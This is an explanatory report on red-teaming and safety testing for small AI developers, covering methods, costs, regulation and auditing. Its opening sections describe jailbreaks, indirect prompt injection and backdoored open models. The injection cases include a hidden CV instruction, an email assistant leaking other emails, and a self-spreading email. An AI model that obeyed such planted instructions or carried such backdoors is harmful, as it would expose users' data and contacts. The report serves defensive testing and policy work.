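# Red-teaming and safety testing for small AI developers: what it costs, whether outside testers can be trusted, and how weak testing spreads

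## What red-teaming is and who does it

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make an AI system fail or do harm, so that its developer can fix the faults before someone else finds them. The testers, or red team, type in hostile or odd requests, plant misleading documents where the system will read them, and try to make the system act against its own users. The name comes from war games such as the tabletop game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the practice from there through American Cold War simulations to the National Security Agency, which pioneered red teams for classified computer systems in the 1980s. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise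 up to that time.

People still use the word "red-teaming" loosely. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, defines it as a way of looking for vulnerabilities in a generative model, mainly by entering prompts to see whether the model produces harmful content. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, uses a wider meaning. It describes attacks on whole products, including the ordinary software around the model, and tests in which the red team plays a normal user who runs into a failure by accident. The wider meaning suits small firms better because most of them sell a product rather than a model, and two products built on the same model can be open to quite different attacks.

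A hypothetical startup with 12 staff, $2 million in yearly revenue and 200 business customers sells an email assistant built on a model it rents from a large AI company. The assistant can read customers' mail and send mail in their name. The staff did not train the model and cannot look inside it, but they decide what the assistant is allowed to read and do, and much of the danger comes from those decisions.

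### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer has told it to refuse. For example, a maths tutoring model might be instructed never to give pupils the final answer, but reveal it when a pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists this kind of role-play among the techniques that make a model's tendency to follow instructions conflict with its safety training. Other jailbreaks put the request in a form that the safety training did not cover but the model still understands, such as Morse code or a less common language.

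In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model acts on them against the user's interests. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, because a user can also type an injection in directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives a harmless example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve their CV for interview.

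The trick works because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in the model firmly separates instructions from data. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data apart. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fixed this way. He recommends limiting the damage instead, by giving a model that is reading a stranger's email no more power than the stranger would have. This is hard for the email startup to do, because its customers pay for an assistant that reads strangers' emails and acts on them.

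On 5 December 2025 the security firm PromptArmor told Superhuman, which makes an email assistant, that a single malicious email could make the assistant leak the contents of other emails. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail, without ever opening the malicious email. The assistant then sent the attacker material from dozens of other emails, some of it financial, legal or medical. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on 8 December and kept issuing fixes until shortly before the two companies disclosed the fault on 12 January 2026.

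### How red-teaming differs from other checks

A customer who asks the startup for proof of testing might mean a red-team report, a benchmark score, a penetration test, an audit or a certificate, and these reveal different faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for checking the companies that build the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation running it, "verification" for confirming whether a particular claim is true, and "assessment" for both.

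The Superhuman leak illustrates what red-teaming is for. The assistant could read mail from strangers and also reach private mail, and the combination caused the harm. Neither a standard list of questions put to the model nor a check of the company's passwords or paperwork would have exposed this problem.

A benchmark test is such a standard list. It gives every model the same prompts and usually scores the answers automatically. The industry group MLCommons released one in 2024 with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Suppose the AI company updates the startup's rented model, and the share of harmful requests it goes along with rises from 1% to 4%. A red team that found a few bad answers both before and after the update could easily miss the change, but a benchmark would detect it because the prompts stayed the same. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark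 measures only harms that somebody has already thought of.

Penetration testers attack ordinary software, such as logins, servers and outdated components. Their work overlaps with that of AI red teams. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, found an old version of a common video-processing tool in one AI video product. An attacker could have used a specially made file to exploit it and reach the company's internal systems. Testing the model only through conversation would not have revealed this flaw.

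In an audit, a qualified party checks a firm's records, technology and claims against stated criteria and writes a conclusion. Suppose the startup promises customers that it retests the assistant after every model update, but its logs record only two tests for nine updates. Only someone who reads the logs would discover the missing tests. An audit's conclusion deserves more confidence when the auditor could see more and took less on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four grades of confidence, called assurance levels.

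Certification is a public statement by a certifying body that a firm or product meets a published standard, usually after an audit. It can catch gaps the firm made no claims about. For example, if the standard requires a procedure for closing the accounts of departed staff and the startup has none, the startup should fail, even if a penetration tester would have found none of those accounts still open that week.

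In practice, these checks don't always catch what they are designed to catch. Paradox.ai makes a hiring chatbot that most McDonald's franchisees use. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the company had announced in 2019 that it had passed audits against two well-known security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and that it had penetration tests every year. In June 2025 the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an old test account by entering "123456" as both username and password. A second fault then let them view other applicants' records by changing a number. *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh) reports that they had first tried prompt injection on the chatbot, without success.

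Carroll and Curry say they could have accessed the records of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) disputes the scale, saying that most of the chat records held no personal information and that the pair viewed the details of five candidates. It also concedes that none of the company's penetration tests had found the problem, though such tests are meant to find problems of this kind. As for the audits, Paradox.ai told Krebs that its contractors did not have to meet its internal security standards in 2019. A buyer who sees a certificate should ask what it covered and when.

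### The four phases of an exercise

Ofcom divides a red-team exercise into planning, running, analysing and acting. In its fictional example, a company wants to add a chatbot to a social media service popular with children and is worried about content that promotes eating disorders.

Planning starts with choosing the team, which may mix generalists such as software testers, specialists in the harm at issue, and engineers who can automate parts of the work. The team then decides whether to look for any unexpected problem or target one harm, and writes scenarios. Some involve innocent use, some deliberate misuse, and some attempts to get past safety filters, for instance by misspelling a forbidden word. Ofcom's fictional team invents one child who comes across the content while chatting about exercise and another who is already ill and searches in code words. The email startup might instead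 invent a fraudster posing as a supplier, or an employee trying to read the boss's mail.

In the running phase, the team carries out the attacks. Human testers can follow a hunch when something starts to work. Automated red-teaming loses some of this flexibility but can run many more attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes its three usual parts: a model that writes attacks, the target that answers them, and a model that judges whether each attack succeeded. The attacking model can use those judgments to refine its next attempt. Ofcom's fictional team writes prompts by hand, then has a language model vary them until there are 10,000. At that volume, the exercise begins to resemble a benchmark, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automation has made the two harder to distinguish.

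Analysis usually produces an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 300 of the 10,000 prompts yield harmful content, the rate is 3%. People disagree about what this rate proves, but breaking it down by type of attack is still useful. The fictional team learns that its chatbot is weaker on images than on text, and that role-play works especially well against it. Some testers grade the answers more finely. The safety firm ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates a model that refused a dangerous request from one that failed to recognise it, because the second may comply once it becomes more capable.

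The firm then has to act, by retraining the model, filtering its inputs or outputs, restricting access, or cancelling the release. The email startup might require the user to click to approve anything the assistant sends. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip this phase because they are eager to launch, which makes the other three phases of little use. Ofcom also advises a new assessment after every major change, because each adjustment to a model alters its chance of producing harmful content. This is harder for a firm that rents its model, because the provider may be the one that changes it.

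### Who does the testing, and what they can reach

The companies that make models test them before release, but they have to guess what thousands of customers will build. Firms that build products know their own users and can test for the harms those users are likely to meet. Outsiders also do much of the testing. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, includes staff at outsourcing firms who test other companies' systems. Heinzelmann and Port (2025), in *stealing emails via prompt injections*, report that more and more customers ask their security firm, ERNW, specifically to check AI applications. In their own demonstration, they targeted an AI email client and found a working injection. The social media company Snap paid freelance hackers for each fault they found in its AI features, and one of its safety staff was surprised how many of them got past the filters without knowing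 much about AI.

A developer's own staff have easier access to the system and its records than outside testers do, but they may test it less strictly. For this reason, *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), treats self-assessment as a starting point for independent evaluation and as unlikely to be enough alone.

The tests a small developer can run depend on how it got its model, and most of all on whether it has the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves.

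| Small developer | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | Training data, weights and finished product | Nothing is closed to it in principle, but no larger company has tested the model first |
| Adapts an open model | The downloaded weights, its own changes to them, and the product | Usually the original training data, and so whatever someone may have planted there |
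| Builds on a rented model | Its own instructions, filters and permissions, and the product as a whole | The weights, the training data and the provider's internal safeguards |

The middle row carries a hidden risk, because someone can train a model to misbehave whenever a certain word or phrase appears and then offer it for download. NIST cites research in which such backdoors persisted after later users had fine-tuned the model (trained it further for their own purposes) or given it extra safety training. A startup could therefore adapt an open model carefully and still release a product that contains a backdoor.

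The firm that rents a model has black-box access, which means it can send inputs and observe outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple hand-made attacks often work as well as mathematical ones that require the weights, and sometimes better, so the email startup can learn a lot about its own product by testing it by hand. It cannot learn how well the provider tested the underlying model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the model it builds on has also been audited, and a firm of 12 people cannot require its provider to do that.

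The startup, its customers and any government thinking of regulating it then face three questions. Who pays for testing, when a firm with 12 staff may need many of the same tests as one with 12,000? Who can vouch for the testers, when a customer cannot easily tell from a clean report whether the search was thorough? And who is harmed when the testing is weak? The harm can reach beyond the 200 business customers. NIST describes a malicious email that instructs an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, and most of those people will never have heard of the startup.

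## Finding out which testing duties apply to a small developer

Before working out who should pay for testing, a founder needs to know which tests anyone can require. That depends mostly on what the firm builds, where it sells, how much computation went into training the model, how much revenue the firm has, and what its customers demand. Considering these in order saves work, because an early answer can make a later question irrelevant. For example, a firm that has trained no model of its own can usually ignore the laws that use revenue as a cut-off.

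### What the product does and where the customers are

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. It bases many duties on a system's purpose, so a three-person firm can have to run the same tests as a large one, though with lighter paperwork. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems count as "high-risk" when used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

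If the email startup added a feature that ranks job applications as they arrive in a customer's inbox, the product would be high-risk. Renting the model wouldn't change that, because the startup is the one offering it for hiring. A feature that only moved applications into a folder might not be high-risk, since the Act has an exception for narrow procedural tasks. The startup would still have to register it in an EU database, though the entry now needs less information, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

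The maker of a high-risk system must test it before sale against performance measures chosen in advance, and must make it resistant to attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool it. The maker can check most stand-alone systems itself. The main exception is biometrics, where a firm that has not followed the official standards needs approval from an outside body. AI in a product such as a medical device counts as high-risk only if the product already needs outside approval, so the maker of a high-risk system of this kind always needs an outside check.

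None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the starting date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and late national preparations made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The delay gives the standards committee time to finish, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes. A founder who wants to start testing now therefore has the Act's general requirements to work from but few agreed details.

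The Omnibus also added a ban that took effect much sooner, on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A company breaks the ban by selling a system meant for this, or by selling a general image tool that lacks reasonable safeguards and from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images. The regulation does not require a specific test. But under its recitals, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A startup would probably have to attack its own product to demonstrate this.

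Such an attack carries its own legal risk, because making the images can be a crime even in a test. Under the recitals, red-teaming for child abuse material is acceptable where national law provides a defence, so a founder has to check that law before asking anyone to run the test.

### How much computation trained the model, and how much the firm earns

In the EU, the testing duties for general-purpose models, such as the one the email startup rents, depend mainly on how much computation was used to train them. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming), and document the work.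 These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties have no revenue cut-off, so a small lab that trained a model this large would have the same testing duties as Google.

The Act lets the provider do this testing itself. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, but its safety chapter requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A signatory can do without outsiders if its model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A small provider may well need the second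 exception, since it competes with much richer companies for the same few testers. It would be wise to record whom it asked and what they replied.

A startup that adapts an open model usually has none of these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it takes on the duties of a model provider only if its own training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

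Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, the largest general-purpose ones. They are California's SB 53 (2025), New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. All three laws define a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU figure), including later fine-tuning. They define a "large frontier developer" as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

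These laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without real human supervision, or a model evading control. A leak like the one at Superhuman would fall far short of this definition.

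SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require it to hire any. A frontier developer with less revenue must publish a much simpler report with facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and need not mention testing. Frontier developers of either size must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

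New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main differences are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and a new office in the state's financial services department that can add reporting rules. Smaller frontier developers, as well as large ones, must produce the basic report and incident reports, although Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the act as applying only to large ones. The main penalty clause, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, does apply only to large developers. Illinois has the same arrangement.

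Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) found no such requirement elsewhere in the United States. The auditor must check whether the developer did what the act and its own framework require, but does not have to attack the model. The duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, and the rest of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

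| Rule | Who it covers | Testing it requires | Outside tester | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Makers of any size, by use | Tests before sale against preset measures; resistance to attack | Rarely for stand-alone systems; yes for AI in products that need outside approval | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (in products) |
| EU AI Act: ban on abusive sexual imagery | Makers of any size whose systems can generate it | No named test, but safeguards must demonstrably work | No | 2 December 2026 |
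| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Model evaluation, including red-teaming | Only for signatories of the Code, with two exceptions | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | No set test; large developers publish how they assess risk | No | 1 January 2026 |
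| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly compliance audit of large developers | Yes, for the audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, defends their emphasis on disclosure. Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That may be right for the companies the laws cover, but because of this emphasis, a founder can read all three laws without learning what test to run.

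The California and New York definitions of a frontier developer count the computing power that "the person has used", so a startup that does a modest amount of fine-tuning on someone else's very large open model should not qualify. The Illinois definition leaves those words out and refers to a person who trains a frontier model with the required amount of computing power. It probably means the same thing, but a startup in this position has good reason to ask a lawyer.

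The thresholds may also change. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions California faces. People disagree about where to set the thresholds. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the assessors rather than the firms they assess.

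### Proposals that are not yet law

Congress could replace the state frontier laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares two proposals that would do so. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, would require third-party evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and it sets rules on who may be an evaluator. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and *Politico* published a leaked copy on 16 October. The draft also requires third-party evaluators but lets them certify themselves, and it gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them later. Both proposals would leave state child-safety laws in place, which matters to a startup with young users. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would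 revise the part that overrides state law.

Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed another federal framework. In response, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal law must override state rules to do any good, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. President Trump made a similar complaint in a December 2025 executive order, which claimed that varied state rules are especially hard on startups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. This complaint is weak so far for frontier laws, because the three states share both thresholds and a startup below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under any of them. It is stronger for state laws on other uses of AI, which do not share a single cut-off.

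More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Massachusetts and Michigan among those built around published safety frameworks. A Massachusetts Senate provision on independent evaluators is also pending. A founder doesn't need to act on these proposals yet, but should check who is covered if one passes, because its thresholds may differ from those in existing laws.

### What customers and insurers demand

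A business customer can ask for tests that no law requires and refuse to buy until it sees the results. The request usually comes in a security questionnaire, a long form about how the supplier protects data. For an AI product, the buyer might ask who last tested it for prompt injection, what they found, and whether the supplier retests when the underlying model changes. The contract may then turn the answers into promises. If the email startup answers "yes" to yearly outside testing because it plans to start next spring, it could be in breach as soon as it signs.

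Customers with personal data from the EU have a legal reason to ask about testing. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company that handles such data for others to secure it and, where the risk calls for it, to test its safeguards regularly. The contract must also let the customer audit the supplier. These duties have applied since 2018, with no computation or revenue threshold. The GDPR doesn't mention red-teaming, but an assistant that reads people's mail handles a lot of personal data, and a test that left out malicious emails would miss an obvious danger.

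Many buyers also want a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. Buyers generally prefer a Type 2 report, which also covers how well the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The company largely chooses its own controls, and the criteria do not require red-teaming. A startup could therefore get a clean report without anyone testing how its assistant handles a malicious email, so a buyer who wants that test has to ask for it separately.

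AIUC-1 addresses the email startup's risk more directly. It is a standard for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that arranges insurance for such agents, launched it in 2025. The standard calls for outside tests for problems such as harmful output, invented answers and unsafe use of tools, with repeat testing every three months. For the email startup, unsafe use of tools would include sending a message the user never approved. AIUC-1 is voluntary unless a customer or insurer requires it. The company that launched it also has a commercial interest in its adoption.

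Insurers ask their own questions when a firm applies for cover, and a wrong answer can lead to the firm losing its policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company. Travelers argued that the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor login on the application, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. A false statement about AI testing could also lead to a voided policy. Cover for AI is also narrowing in places. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. A founder should check for such an exclusion before assuming that a well-tested product is insured.

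A startup that rents its model is also bound by the provider's terms, which typically forbid certain uses and let the provider cut off customers who break them. If the startup's whole product runs on that model, losing access could hurt it more than a fine.

### Running the email startup through the questions

Suppose that 180 of the startup's 200 customers are in the United States and 20 are in Germany. The AI Act and the GDPR both apply to the startup because of its German customers. Handling email is not a high-risk use under the Act, and the assistant makes no images, so the startup's duties under the Act are mostly lighter ones, such as taking measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. No frontier law requires the startup to test anything, because it has trained no model, and the duty to test the underlying model stays with the company that made it. The startup's revenue of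 $2 million is also only 1/250 of the state threshold.

The startup's customers might require a lot of testing. A hospital group might insist on a yearly penetration test by an outside firm and a prompt-injection test after every model update. A bank might want a Type 2 report before signing. A four-person design studio might ask for nothing. The startup will probably test to the standard of its most demanding customer, since all 200 customers use the same product.

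So contracts bind this startup sooner than frontier laws, but mainly because the frontier laws may never bind it, though they could still affect it indirectly. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Peltz and Lawrence (2025) expected that most companies would escape direct regulation but might feel the law through "vendor diligence", the checks that buyers make on suppliers. Airia, which sells AI governance software, goes further and states that the Illinois duties will be passed on to customers through contracts. Both are forecasts rather than counts of signed contracts, and Airia gains if its readers believe it. The Illinois act has no clause requiring frontier developers to pass their duties on to customers.

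Whether contracts or the law first require testing also depends on what a startup sells and to whom. A company selling hiring software to large European employers will probably face their questionnaires well before December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin. For a startup with a consumer image app in Europe, the law came first, because the ban on abusive imagery already applies and individual users do not send questionnaires. A startup that sells a text-only companion chatbot to American adults could go years without anyone asking to see test results.

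## Estimating what testing costs and how heavily it falls on small firms

A startup that has promised its customers yearly tests must budget for them, but few cost figures are published. Ofcom found that no firm discloses the full cost of a red-team exercise. A founder therefore has to estimate the total by adding up the costs of staff time, specialist knowledge, computing, outside fees, repairs, retesting and late release. Some of these costs grow with the product, while others are largely fixed.

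### Staff time and specialist knowledge

Ofcom did estimate the labour for its fictional social media company, the one worried about eating-disorder content. The company is large and has never run such an exercise. The work takes 143 person-days: 43 to assemble the team, set the scope and write scenarios, 55 to run the attacks, 30 to analyse the results and 15 to write the report. The team has 12 members, as many people as the email startup employs in total.

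Ofcom doesn't give a cost for those days, but it reports that OpenAI paid outside experts about $100 an hour to test GPT-4. At that rate, and with eight-hour days, the exercise would cost $114,400, or nearly 6% of the startup's revenue. A small firm can do much less, as Ofcom notes that an exercise can consist of one person looking at a handful of harms.

The attacks and the analysis take longer when a product has more features, works in more languages or could cause more kinds of harm. Planning and report-writing also take longer, but the increase is smaller. Hardly any of the work depends on the number of customers, since an assistant with 20,000 customers needs roughly the same attacks as one with 200. Automation helps mainly with the 55 days of running attacks. Even if software did all of that, 88 days of work would remain.

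Specialists cost extra. OpenAI had 50 of them test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, which would cost $50,000 to $200,000 at $100 an hour. Anthropic paid crowdworkers, who need no special expertise, $15 to $20 an hour. The email startup might hire a fraud investigator for a week, at about $4,000. A health chatbot in three languages would need several specialists.

### Computing

Automated attacks are cheap by comparison. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 70 security puzzles, each of which required the model to trick or break into an AI system. An attempt cost $0.13 on average with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 27 of the puzzles, and $6.70 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 43.

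Failed attempts cost more than successful ones because the attacking model ran until it succeeded or reached 100 steps. No successful attempt cost more than $6.06, while one failure cost $133.35. A well-defended product can therefore cost more to test than a weak one.

*AutoRISE* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, shows a similar pattern. Each successful jailbreak cost $0.07 on targets that were easy to jailbreak and $0.29 on harder ones. A low cost per jailbreak is therefore a poor guide for a budget, since a firm that has fixed its product well may pay for a long search that finds nothing.

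Most of the *AutoRISE* bill went on grading, because three models read every prompt and answer to judge whether the attack had worked. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) puts the cost of preparing an automated prompt-injection tester at about $20 in model fees, excluding a coding assistant subscription. *AgenticRed* (2026) reports spending $500 to $1,000 on a five-day search for better attack methods, nearly all of it on renting processors.

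Repeating attacks raises these costs. An attack can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so testers need to try it many times. If a malicious email fools the assistant 1% of the time, the startup would need about 300 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen even once. At the *AIRTBench* averages, testing this one attack would cost between $39 and $2,010.

### Repairs, retesting and late release

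Ofcom left repairs out of its estimate because they depend on what the testers find. Adding a filter might take an afternoon, but fixing a fault in how a product handles permissions can take weeks. Superhuman was still issuing fixes about a month after PromptArmor reported its email leak.

The cost of retesting depends on how often the product or its underlying model changes. Each retest should cost less than the first test because the firm can reuse its scenarios and tools. Ofcom expects costs to fall with experience, and the tester in *Agent Against Agent* can save successful attacks to a library for reuse.

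The cost of a delayed release is the hardest to estimate. Weiyue Wu and Shaoshan Liu run PerceptIn, which makes small self-driving vehicles. Their *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021) reports that it took at least eight months to bring a technically ready vehicle into commercial service. Much of that time was spent getting national and local permits, which an email assistant does not need.

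Technical standards can also delay a release. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard, and about 35 were planned for the EU AI Act. The email startup is more likely to be delayed by a customer who waits for a test report before signing. Its average customer pays $10,000 a year, so each month of waiting costs it about $830.

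### What outsiders charge

Sellers publish asking prices, and buyers may pay less. Standard Intelligence, which sells help with AI Act compliance, lists €1,000 to €1,500 a day for someone to assess an AI system and €1,500 to €2,500 for a legal adviser. ContextQA, a testing company, estimates that evaluating a simple AI agent costs a few thousand dollars a year and a complex one tens of thousands. Both companies benefit if readers budget generously.

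Full audits of the companies that build the most capable models cost far more. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates prices for its four assurance levels and describes the estimates as very uncertain.

| Assurance level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Gaps between the documents and what staff really do | $300,000 to $600,000 |
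| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's inner workings, test logs, incident records and staff in several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision the auditor chooses | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
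| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and sites, with surprise inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the company followed its release procedure. Level 3 is very difficult today and level 4 is not yet possible. Nobody can buy either yet, so their prices are guesses.

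A level 1 audit would cost the email startup 15% to 30% of its $2 million in revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same audit would cost 0.06% to 0.12%. The larger company would probably have more systems to check and so pay more, but not 250 times as much.

This calculation shows how a fixed cost works, but the startup is unlikely to get such a bill. The audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* are designed for frontier companies, whose systems are at most about a year behind the best. The figure would be more realistic for a small lab that trained its own frontier model.

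Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, make the same point about profit. They compare a hypothetical startup with $2 million in revenue and a "tech giant" with $20 million, each with $200,000 in fixed compliance costs. When that cost triples to $600,000, the startup's operating margin falls from 13% to -7%, while the larger firm's falls from 22% to 20%. The example assumes that both firms face the same fixed cost, so it illustrates how such costs can hurt small firms more but doesn't show how common this is.

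A small firm may need more labour than a large one for the same system. Standard Intelligence estimates that preparing one system for the AI Act takes the equivalent of 1.65 full-time staff at a small organisation and 1.35 at a large one. This is also a seller's estimate, but the difference is plausible because a large company usually already has compliance staff.

### The dispute over the cost of the EU AI Act

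The best-known estimate comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. Wu and Liu report that it put compliance at €29,277 a year for an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost. This figure covers much more than testing, including paperwork and human oversight.

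The estimate left out the quality management system that the Act requires of firms selling high-risk AI, a documented set of procedures for designing, checking and correcting the product. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that led the study, put the cost of building one from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. At the top of that range, building the system and maintaining it for a year would cost just over €400,000.

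That is about the most that Mueller (2021), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated a small or medium-sized firm could expect to pay for one high-risk product. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that a cost of that size would cut profit by 40% at a firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin. Mueller put the cost to the whole EU economy at €31 billion over five years.

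CEPS objected that only firms without a quality system would have to build one, and that far fewer uses of AI would count as high-risk than Mueller assumed. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 figure came from an expert discussing companies of 100 employees, whereas Mueller had applied it to firms of up to 50. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff also argued that most companies making AI systems already have quality systems, so counting the cost would be "misleading". Mueller replied that the dispute depends on how many AI systems count as high-risk.

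The Commission's argument is convincing for a maker of medical devices, which would need a quality system anyway, but much weaker for a software startup of 12 people. The email startup would face none of the cost that the Commission left out unless it added its feature for ranking job applications. If it did, it could face a large part of that cost, unless it could use a simpler system.

In a more recent estimate, the industry body DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, compared with €60.2 billion for EU cybersecurity rules, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. A founder can infer little about one firm's bill from a total for the whole economy. Nobody can yet check any of these forecasts against what firms pay, because the high-risk duties have not begun.

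### What happened to firms that had to comply

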